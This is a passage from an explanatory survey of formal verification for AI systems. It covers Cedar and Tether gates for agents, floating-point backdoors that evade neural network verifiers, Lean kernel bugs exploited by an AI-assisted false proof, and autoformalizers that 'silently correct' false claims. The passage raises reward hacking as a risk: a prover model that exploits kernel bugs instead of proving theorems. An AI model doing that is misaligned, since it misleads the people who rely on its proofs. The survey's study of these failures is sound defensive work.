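The analysis is sound and complete, which Rice's theorem rules out for programs in general. Cedar's designers avoid this limit by not allowing policies to be arbitrary programs. A Cedar policy cannot add up this month's payments, for example, so the application would have to calculate the total and supply it with the request.

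Small differences in how someone writes a rule can matter. If a request arrives without an amount, the forbid policy above causes an error, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error. The permit policy still matches, so the payment goes out. We could instead write a single policy that permits a payment if the amount is at most 100 or somebody has approved the payment. An error would then leave no matching permit policy, and Cedar would refuse the payment. But if a colleague later added a policy that permits all payments by the finance team, the limit would no longer apply to that team, whereas the forbid policy would still enforce it.

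Cedar has tools to catch both problems. A validator checks the policies against a schema, which lists what each kind of request contains, and rejects any policy that might read an attribute the request lacks. The solver can compare the rules before and after the colleague's change and produce a request that only the new rules allow, such as an unapproved payment of 101 by someone in finance.

### What the Cedar proofs cover

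Cutler and colleagues modeled Cedar in Lean and proved several properties of the model. For example, Cedar always refuses a request that matches a forbid policy, and it allows a request only if a permit policy matches. They also proved that a policy accepted by the validator cannot cause the kinds of error the validator is meant to catch, provided that the request and data fit the schema. The work uncovered several bugs in the design.

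The proofs apply to the Lean model, but the production software is written in Rust. Developers run both on many random inputs and compare the results. Matching results are strong evidence that the two agree, but they don't rule out differences on untested inputs.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extended the proofs to the tools that analyze policies. The Lean models come to 2,239 lines and the proofs to 21,747, which took 505 person-hours to write. Once this was in place, modeling and proving five analyses took one working day. One of the five checks whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests. The proofs assume that the SMT solver gives correct answers.

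AWS has offered Cedar as a gate for AI agents since March 2026, according to its announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that blocks every call unless a policy permits it. The gateway also hides tools that the agent could never call under the policies, much as a shield can give a learning agent a list of allowed actions.

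The same article distinguishes facts that come from the user's login, which the model cannot change, from the arguments of a tool call, which the model writes. In the payment rule, the amount can be an argument because it is the amount the tool will pay, but the approval has to come from a source other than the arguments.

Administrators can describe their rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. The analysis then looks for signs of a mistake, such as a policy that never matches anyone because it requires customers to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". In *Securing the agentic era* (2026), Google announced formal verification for CEL, another policy language, partly because AI agents now write policies themselves.

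### Gates for shell commands

A payment tool states the amount in its arguments, so the gate can check what the call will do. Coding agents are harder to check, because a command that runs a script may do anything the script contains. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records what the command does and translates the record into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", which a gate written in Lean then checks. If the gate allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards the changes.

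The gate attaches a label to each file and updates the labels as data moves. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and tries to upload it again. The second upload uses the same command as the first, but the gate blocks it because the report now carries the inventory's label.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never sees any. The proofs cover sequences of any length, but only of the simple actions. The translation from real commands into these actions has no proof, so the researchers tested it on randomly generated workflows. To be cautious, Tether assumes that if a program reads one file and then writes another, data passed between them. This can cause false alarms, as an analyzer's approximations can.

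### What the rules refuse

A gate that refused every payment would satisfy the payment rule, so the proof doesn't show how much useful work the agent can still do. Researchers have to measure that separately.

On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. These runs contained only actions that Tether can model. The researchers also used runs from the benchmarks to refine their policy, so the results may be somewhat worse on new tasks. In 50 of the 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. Another 17 happened mainly because a search command opened every file, including secret ones. On the same runs, Claude Code's Auto Mode with default settings, which uses a language model to review each command, blocked 91.6% of the attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs.

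Blocking even 4.7% of harmless runs can be a lot when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, then among 100,000 runs Tether would block 100 attacks and about 4,700 harmless runs, so roughly 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. The developer could send these cases to a person instead, but AWS warns that people who have to approve too many actions get tired of checking them. A company choosing a limit for the payment rule has the same problem, since lowering the limit from 100 to 10 would stop more bad payments but might generate so many requests that people approve them without looking.

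Such rules also cannot detect some attacks. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can be judged only by understanding what the agent writes.

Yu and colleagues tested a gate for AgentDojo's banking tasks that allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, while the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The size of that second drop is very uncertain because there were only 16 tasks. One of the payments the gate refused was legitimate. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill, but the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill, and the gate could not distinguish it from one an attacker had inserted.

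The loss of usefulness was much greater when the agent's job was to act on things it had read. In AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging app Slack, one corrected rule reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, a drop few companies would accept, however strong the guarantee.

A gate can also make an agent more useful. On an airline customer service benchmark, Yu and colleagues' gate reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent succeeded more consistently over repeated attempts. When the gate refuses a call, it returns the rule that the call broke, so the agent can try something else.

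Badly written rules cause some refusals. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules, and found that 37% of its 79 candidate rules for the airline had defects that simple checks could detect. In a retail policy, the rule "authenticate the user before any action" blocked the tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could start.

Simple checks cannot catch a rule that works as written but misstates the policy. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the language model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. To find such mistakes, Yu and colleagues replay the rules on recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. This rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

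## What a valid proof can still get wrong

A researcher who tested a program verified in Lean found two bugs that its proofs had not ruled out. One was a memory error in the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on, so the machine did not behave as the proofs assumed. The other allowed a denial-of-service attack, which the proofs did not cover because nobody had specified that it must be impossible. A proof can be valid even if the machine differs from the mathematical object in the proof or the specification differs from what people wanted.

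### Why the order of additions matters

Verifiers for neural networks usually treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. A sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, as in the earlier example with 100,000,000. A 32-bit float keeps 24 binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Just above that, only even numbers fit, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. A 64-bit float keeps 53 binary digits, so the same addition is exact.

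Each unit in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. A GPU splits such a sum into groups, adds up the groups in parallel and then combines the results. The grouping affects rounding, so the total can vary with the GPU, the software library and even the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). In an ordinary network the differences are tiny and change the answer only when two scores are nearly equal. But a proof is supposed to cover every case, including networks designed to exploit these differences.

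### Backdoors that depend on the machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neural networks whose answers depend on how the machine does addition. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a unit, called a detector, that responds to this difference. One detector adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In this order every intermediate result is exact, and the sum is 512. If the machine instead starts with 2²⁴, then adds the ones and finally −2²⁴, rounding discards each 1 and the sum is 0. The network classifies digits normally when the detector outputs 512 and gives wrong answers when it outputs 0.

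A verifier that applies interval arithmetic in the original order gets the interval [512, 512]. This interval is correct for exact real numbers but excludes the 0 that another machine can produce, so the verifier never checks the case in which the network misbehaves. Szász and colleagues prove that whenever a machine may add in any order, there are sums for which an interval calculation misses a possible result. The same holds for more precise methods such as CROWN. A verifier that is sound for the theoretical network can therefore be unsound for the network people use.

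On the same GPU and with the same library, one of their networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

The researchers tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which the competition winner α,β-CROWN builds on. All eight found the backdoor in that network, but they all missed the one based on 512 ones and another that depends on whether the machine uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The precision-dependent backdoor worked as designed, but the one based on 512 ones never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried, so that failure is still theoretical.

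To plant such a backdoor, an attacker must control the weights and know something about the machine that will run them. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce large weights that cancel so neatly. The result matters most to someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to show that it is safe. The problem extends beyond backdoors. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration that changing the order of operations alone can make a network misclassify an input.

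### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

The organizers of the annual verification competition ran into the same problem even with no attacker involved. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another. For example, if the output must not exceed 1, one machine might compute 1.00000012, the next 32-bit number above 1, while another computes exactly 1. The organizers therefore scored the 2025 contest both with and without a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of the tools in fifth and sixth place.

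Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance can also change the property being checked. Suppose a network's output reaches 0.99995 but never exceeds the limit of 1. If the organizers accept any output within 0.0001 of breaking the limit as a counterexample, this network has both a valid proof and a valid counterexample.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample on a CPU with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that came within 0.0001 of a violation still earned full points, but only an exact violation could count against a tool that had reported a proof. They acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle what happens in borderline cases on other machines.

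### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice because a tool reports wrong and right proofs the same way. In the 2023 competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool had found a counterexample to any of them, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made such errors easier to catch with *SoundnessBench*, a set of networks built to have known counterexamples. They picked a random point near the edge of an input box and trained the network to give a wrong answer there while resisting attacks in the rest of the box. They kept only the counterexamples that strong search methods failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks. A tool that reports a proof for any box containing one of them must have a bug. The benchmark also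 includes boxes without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

The researchers tested four verifiers and found bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use the same library to compute bounds, and it mishandled average pooling, an operation that slides a window across an image and replaces the values in each window with their average. The library treated the window as always moving by its own width, so the bounds were wrong when a network moved it by a different distance. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

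Most of the networks exposed no bugs, so these tools are probably right most of the time. But the competition checks tools against each other, and the shared bug weakens that check because two tools that use the same faulty library may agree on a wrong proof. Kaulen and colleagues added networks from SoundnessBench to the competition in 2025.

### The Lean kernel bugs

Proof assistants are less exposed to such errors because only their small kernel has to be correct. But in July 2026, the developers of Lean fixed two kernel bugs, either of which could be used to prove a false statement.

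One of them came to light on July 25, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The "disproof" exploited a missing check in how the kernel handled data types. When certain parameters of a type did not appear in its data, they dropped out of a definition that the kernel generated and checked, so the kernel never examined them. Putting an invalid expression in such a parameter made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

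Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A user would have been very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, because Lean normally checks these parameters before they reach the kernel. The disproof used a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

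The usual defense against kernel bugs is to check a proof again with independent software. A separate checker, nanoda, did not share the kernel's missing-check bug, but a week-old version of it accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. The nanoda bug had just been reported and fixed, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied the design of that part of the kernel. The release notes for Lean (2026) advise anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

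The other bug mattered less because it worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. But according to the release notes for Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that can find kernel bugs help developers fix them, but a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted could also learn to use such bugs instead of proving the theorem.

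### Matching the proof to the machine

One way to deal with rounding is to include it in the proof. Astrée could do this because C code largely fixes the order of operations and a standard limits the rounding error of each operation. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds on a neural network are also sound in practice if the machine is deterministic and the verifier follows the machine's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules.

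If the order is unknown, the verifier can allow for all possible orders. A textbook result limits the rounding error from adding n numbers in any order to

(n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit floats. For the detector with 512 ones, this gives an allowance of about 1,026. The verifier would have to consider every value from −514 to 1,538, which includes the dangerous 0.

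The drawback is that the allowance applies to ordinary networks too. When a unit adds 1,000 numbers of size 0.1, the allowance is only about 0.006, but it occurs at every unit and later layers can amplify it. If a machine did the same addition entirely in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the allowance would be about 390, even though the sum can never exceed 100. GPUs usually avoid this extreme case by keeping running totals in 32 bits.

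Developers can also make the machine more predictable. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different responses. They then rewrote the GPU programs so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In their speed test, the rewritten programs took about 60% longer to generate text. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits.

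Neither approach protects against bugs in the verifier. To guard against those, the verifier can produce a certificate that a much simpler program checks. For the earlier proof that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1 when x lies between −1 and 1, the certificate could consist of the two straight lines that bound the units from above. The checker confirms that both bounds hold on the range and adds them using exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found them. If the verifier split the problem into cases, the certificate needs such an argument for each one, so it can become very long. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are tied to a specific verifier. A certificate for the network in exact arithmetic also does not show that the deployed network, with its rounding errors, behaves the same way.

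### How an impossible assumption proves a false claim

Even a perfect proof checker on a perfectly predictable machine shows only that the theorem is true, and readers may still misunderstand what the theorem means.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example in which a language model had to translate a mathematical claim into Lean. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. This is false, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45. The model, called Kimina, produced

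```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Here `x : ℕ` means that x is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The powers of 3 are therefore 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. Since no x satisfies the assumption, the conclusion can never fail, and Lean will accept a proof of the theorem. If x could be any real number, about 1.46 would satisfy the assumption and the theorem would be false, as it should be. Kimina made x a real number when the claim had the correct answer of 45.

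The same mistake can make a proof about software worthless. Suppose an engineer proves that a payment gate refuses every valid, unapproved payment above 100, but the definition of "valid" excludes all payments above 100. Every gate has this property, including one that executes every payment it receives.

Cornish and colleagues call it silent correction when a system translates a false claim into a true theorem. To measure how often this happens, they took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to math problems and had a language model make each one false. They gave both versions to eight translation systems and used an automated prover to look for proofs of the translations. All four specialized translators often turned false steps into provable theorems. On the harder problems, Goedel, which was best at translating correct steps, made this error most often. The four general-purpose models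 made it less often. A likely cause is that developers train specialized translators to produce statements with proofs, which rewards repairing a mistake. The test misses some bad translations, because a translation can also be true but unrelated to the original claim.

A tool for checking students' proofs showed a similar pattern. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged the tool's Lean translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so it was less reliable on the steps it is meant to catch. Often the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and Lean rejected the literal translation because the dimensions no longer matched. The tool then revised the translation until Lean accepted it, which removed the student's mistake.

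### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Program specifications can go wrong in several ways. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) illustrates them with a program that looks for a number in a sorted list. The program should return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the right answer is 1. The specification has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs.

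| Mistake in the specification | Effect |
|---|---|
| The precondition excludes lists with repeated numbers | A program that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
| The precondition allows unsorted lists | A correct program can fail |
| The postcondition never allows −1 | A correct program fails |
| The postcondition accepts any position of the number | A program that returns 3 instead of 1 can pass |

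An engineer will probably notice a mistake that makes a correct program fail verification. A mistake that lets a faulty program pass is more dangerous because the verifier reports success.

Agarwal and colleagues had language models write specifications for 581 programming contest problems. They tested each specification on the contest's own test cases and on inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right, and other frontier models got between 51.1% and 57.8%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve. A language model asked to review the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests found, so this kind of review was not a good substitute for testing.

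Letting a model see the code while it writes the specification can be risky. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications for faulty programs. When a specification would have let the faulty program pass, the code had usually misled the model (82% of such cases for GPT-5.5), rather than the model just writing something too weak. For example, if the code for a payment gate mistakenly used a limit of 1,000 instead of 100, the model might copy 1,000 into the specification.

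Language models do no better when they have to describe an existing system. In SysMoBench, a benchmark described in a 2026 article for the operating-systems research group SIGOPS, they wrote formal models of eleven concurrent and distributed systems. According to a summary on daily.dev, they scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on matching the real system's behavior. They tended to reproduce the textbook version of a protocol instead of the code they were given. In one case, the formal model kept every vote a server had cast, while the real system replaces a server's old vote with its new one. A proof about elections in that model might not hold for the real system. Coding agents such as Claude Code did considerably better.

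There is good evidence that the newest models make fewer mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. The agent translated 87.2% of them into Lean code that compiled, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed about four fifths of the rejections. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages greatly increased the share that compiled, but nearly half of the gain came from translations that the judges rejected.

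GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better with a single attempt and no tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations. Language models then reviewed the two models' combined 54 rejections more closely and attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, many of the error rates above come from older models and probably overstate how often the best current ones mistranslate a clear statement.

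A formal statement can be wrong even in the easiest case, a short theorem whose intended meaning nobody disputes. One of the textbook statements was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The GPT-5.2 agent's version looked right, but Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore met all the conditions without containing the identity. A reader has to know the library well to see the mistake.

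### Why learned components are harder to specify

Astrée's users did not face this problem, because the C standard already defined the errors that Astrée checks for. Someone has to write the specification for a contest problem, but the problem's text determines which answers are correct. Many learned components, such as the animal picture classifier described earlier, have no comparable definition of an error or a correct answer.

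*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, illustrates the difficulty of writing a specification with a car that has to recognize pedestrians and other objects. A specification for the detector would have to define, in terms of pixels, which images contain a pedestrian. It should count a child half hidden behind a parked car and someone in a wheelchair, but not a person on a poster. People can judge most such images easily, but nobody knows how to turn those judgments into a formula. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole car instead, such as the distance it must keep from other objects. This is easier to state, but the proof then needs a model of the road and of the detector's mistakes.

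Harmful requests are harder still, because the text may not show who is asking or why. A nurse, a worried parent and a poisoner could all ask how much of a certain medicine is dangerous. A classifier given only this question has to treat all three alike, and people disagree about what it should do. Even if they agreed on a policy, they would still need a formula that recognizes every possible wording of the request.

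Language models have the same problem with many ordinary tasks. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes between stating a task clearly and having a way to check the result. A user can clearly ask for references that support a claim, but may have to read each one to check that it supports the claim.

Developers verify other properties in place of correctness, and each has its own weakness. They can prove that a classifier gives the right answer on 10,000 labeled examples, but running it on those examples would show the same thing. If they require it to agree with a larger model on every input within set ranges, it has to repeat the larger model's mistakes there. Local robustness requires only that small changes to an input leave the label unchanged, so a classifier that labels every request harmless satisfies it.

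### Checking the specification

The simplest remedy is to say exactly what the proof covers. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several tasks share. Before anyone can prove it correct, they have to decide whether "correct" means that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or something else. They also have to decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations other tasks can interrupt. Calling the queue verified means very little without these details.

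People then have to compare the formal statement with the informal one. OpenAI published Lean code for about 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 38 of these files do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. OpenAI had not claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume they did.

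The comparison can take a lot of work. Xena mentions a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author knew of nobody who had carefully checked all the ones that matter. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it, because many mistakes in the definitions would have made it false.

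Trying to prove a theorem exposes some mistakes in its statement but not others. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and any attempt to prove it would fail. But if a mistake makes a theorem weaker or gives it an impossible assumption, the proof becomes easier.

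A quick way to test for impossible assumptions is to ask for one example that satisfies them. Kimina's theorem would fail this test because no natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Cedar's search for policies that never match anyone serves the same purpose. To find specifications that are too weak, engineers can write deliberately incorrect programs and see whether the verifier accepts them. For example, if it accepts a program that returns the last position of a number, the specification does not require the first position.

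When the proof is about a model of the code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend generating that model with a conventional translator instead of a language model. Correcting a mistake in one of the translator's rules fixes it for every program, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. Engineers can also run the generated model and the original program on the same random inputs and look for differences, as Cedar's developers do.

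Outsiders also need to be able to run the checker. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's author tried to compile it but didn't have enough memory, and could do so only when Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Most of these checks depend on someone recognizing a wrong result. This is easy for a sorting program, and random tests can cover millions of cases. For a classifier of harmful requests, people have to judge each example, and they may disagree on the cases where the specification is most likely to be wrong.

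## Certification and re-verification after changes

If an aircraft maker relies on a proof about its software, an aviation authority has to accept the proof as evidence before the software enters service, and the maker has to keep the proof valid as the software changes. AI developers rarely need an authority to accept their proofs, but they would have to redo them more frequently because they often retrain or replace models within months. By contrast, the program that Astrée's designers used as a reference had been in service for ten years.

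### When a proof can replace a test

Aviation authorities judge airborne software mainly by DO-178C, a set of guidelines from late 2011. Engineers have to show that a program meets each of its requirements for both normal and abnormal inputs. They traditionally do this with tests, but a supplement called DO-333 lets them replace some tests with proofs.

Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain how engineers can then tell whether they have verified enough. When they rely on tests, they record which parts of the code the tests execute. If no test reaches a line, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may not belong in the program. A proof doesn't execute any lines, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four checks. For a function that limits a rudder command to between −30 and 30 degrees, they would work like this:

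- Every requirement has a proof, and engineers have justified the proof's assumptions, such as the range of a sensor.
- The requirements define the output for every input. If they cover commands below 30 and above 30 but not exactly 30, they fail this check.
- The output depends only on the inputs it should depend on, and not on the cabin temperature, for example.
- The program contains no code that serves no requirement. Engineers have to check this by review or another non-formal analysis.

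Airbus started replacing tests with proofs before DO-333 existed, and had to get the authorities to accept proof as an alternative method. For parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M, engineers write a precise contract for each C function, and a theorem prover checks the code against it. They also have to show that the compiler preserves what they proved. They still test how the functions work together, because they write the higher-level requirements in ordinary language.

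Dassault Aviation has tried proofs on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. Its engineers used to spend about a person-month on each release arguing by hand that abnormal inputs could not break the program's internal assumptions. Setting up an automatic analysis also takes about a person-month, so it saves no time on the first release, but the engineers can rerun it for later releases until the algorithms change substantially. With six releases a year, Dassault would save about five person-months in the first year.

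### Qualifying the verifier

Engineers who use a tool to produce evidence for an authority generally have to qualify it, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use. The document DO-330 explains how. Kästner and colleagues describe a qualification kit for Astrée that lists everything the tool should do and automatically runs at least one test for each item. The authority therefore accepts Astrée's proofs partly because the tool has passed these tests.

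A qualification kit could still miss a bug like the average-pooling one in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT if its tests don't include the case that triggers it.

In 2014, NASA commissioned a study of tool qualification because formal tools had rarely gone through it. Another study for NASA looked at qualifying only a separate program that checks a tool's proof certificates. This would suit neural network verifiers well, because their developers change them every year and would not have to qualify each new version as long as the small checker accepted its certificates.

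### What regulators accept for learned components

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do this with the weights of a neural network, so regulators are writing separate rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance covers formal methods in two places.

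The first concerns robustness in adverse conditions. EASA calls formal methods promising for this but says they seem limited to local evaluations, such as proofs about a small region of inputs. It also suggests using them to search for damaging inputs, which engineers can add to the training data. In a separate objective, EASA wants engineers to verify stability across all the conditions the component is designed for. Proofs could cover that whole range for a network with five inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, but not for one that reads camera images.

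The second concerns converting a trained network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer. Engineers have to show that the conversion preserves the properties they verified earlier, and EASA expects them to need specific methods, such as formal ones, to do so. EASA endorses formal methods more strongly here than it does for robustness. The task also suits verifiers better, because the original network precisely defines the right answer.

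EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that the methods helped assess stability, robustness and intended behavior, but that the tools need to scale better. The estimator supports maintenance on the ground, so a wrong answer is less immediately dangerous than one in flight.

None of this guidance is binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was still moving towards such requirements.

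Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft that covers only networks that are trained on labeled examples and stop learning before deployment. The draft also excludes the two most critical of aviation's five software levels, A and B. Under the draft, a learned component therefore could not replace the A340's flight-control software. The presentation describes an approach based on measured performance and acceptable error, and does not mention formal methods.

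The committee had to deal with about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The committee has left reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train frontier models, for a second edition.

Under EASA's guidance, engineers can reuse little of their earlier work when a network changes. If they fine-tune it for a new task by continuing its training on new data, all 15 objectives for training and checking the model apply again. The same objectives apply again even after an update to the training software. They do not apply again when an unchanged model moves to a new computer, but engineers still have to repeat the checks on the converted version.

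### Which parts of a network proof survive

Earlier, a verifier proved that the output of a small network never exceeds 0.6 when x lies between −1 and 1. The network was

w = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(−2x − 1).

The verifier split the range at x = 0 and used a line with slope 1/2 in each half, which gave a bound of 0.5. Suppose an update multiplies each of the first two terms by a number c.

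The split remains valid for any c, because every x still lies in one of the two halves. The verifier has to recalculate the bounds, though. In the right half, the output is now cx − ReLU(2x − 1). The old line gives an upper bound of cx − x + 0.5, which reaches c − 0.5 at x = 1 if c is above 1. The left half is a mirror image. How much of the proof survives depends on c:

| Value of c | What the verifier can reuse |
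|---|---|
| 1 to 1.1 | The split and the line, since the bound c − 0.5 is at most 0.6 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | Only the split, since it needs a new line with slope c/2, which gives a bound of c/2 |
| Above 1.2 | Nothing, since the output at x = 0.5 is c/2 and the property is false |

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this idea to branch-and-bound. The verifier starts from the old proof's final splits instead of the whole box. In the example, it skips the failed attempt on the whole range and does two calculations instead of three.

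Skipping failed attempts can save only about half the work. If each split divides a region in two, a proof that ends with 1,000 pieces takes 1,999 attempts, of which 999 fail. To save more, the verifier also uses the old proof to estimate which splits were useful. The resulting tool, IVAN, was on average 3.8 times as fast as a verifier starting from scratch on the ACAS Xu networks, and 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers.

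Another option is to prove the property in advance for a range of weights. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a method that replaces each weight with an interval. In the example, one proof can cover every c from 0.9 to 1.1, so an update within that range needs no new calculation.

This seems well suited to quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. If the weights lie between −2 and 2, rounding them to evenly spaced 8-bit values moves each one by at most 0.008, so c would stay well within the range. With 4 bits, a weight can move by 0.13, which may take it outside the range. But errors add up in a larger network. If a unit has 1,000 inputs of size 1, a change of 0.008 in every weight can move its sum by 8. The changes would mostly cancel in practice, but the proof has to allow for the worst case. It also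 has to allow for any rounding of the intermediate results.

A tighter method is to bound the difference between the old and new networks, which would also provide the evidence EASA wants about conversions. With c = 1.01, the outputs differ by 0.01 times the absolute value of x, so by at most 0.01. The old output was at most 0.5, so the new one is at most 0.51. The verifier has to analyze the two networks together, because their separate output ranges, [0, 0.5] and [0, 0.505], would only show that the outputs differ by at most 0.505.

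When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the verifier can keep its bounds for the earlier layers and recalculate only those for the last layer, as the 2021 work also proposes.

Other kinds of reuse depend on the weights staying the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of splits it has already ruled out, so that later searches can skip them. This record stays valid for a smaller box of inputs to the same network. After a weight change, a combination that was impossible may become possible, so the verifier would have to recheck the record.

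Reuse mostly fails when developers replace a network. IVAN requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, because it matches their units one to one. Even with the same architecture, training from a new random start can give each unit a different role. The old splits would still be valid, but probably no more useful than arbitrary ones.

A proof can become useless even if the network it describes has not changed. If a developer replaces the language model that prepares the inputs for the safeNLP classifiers, the same sentences produce different numbers, and the old boxes no longer contain them. Linear probes have the same problem.

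### Proofs that do not mention the weights

The proof about the payment gate doesn't depend on the model, so a developer can replace the model without changing the proof. The same is true of a proof that a file parser never writes outside its buffer.

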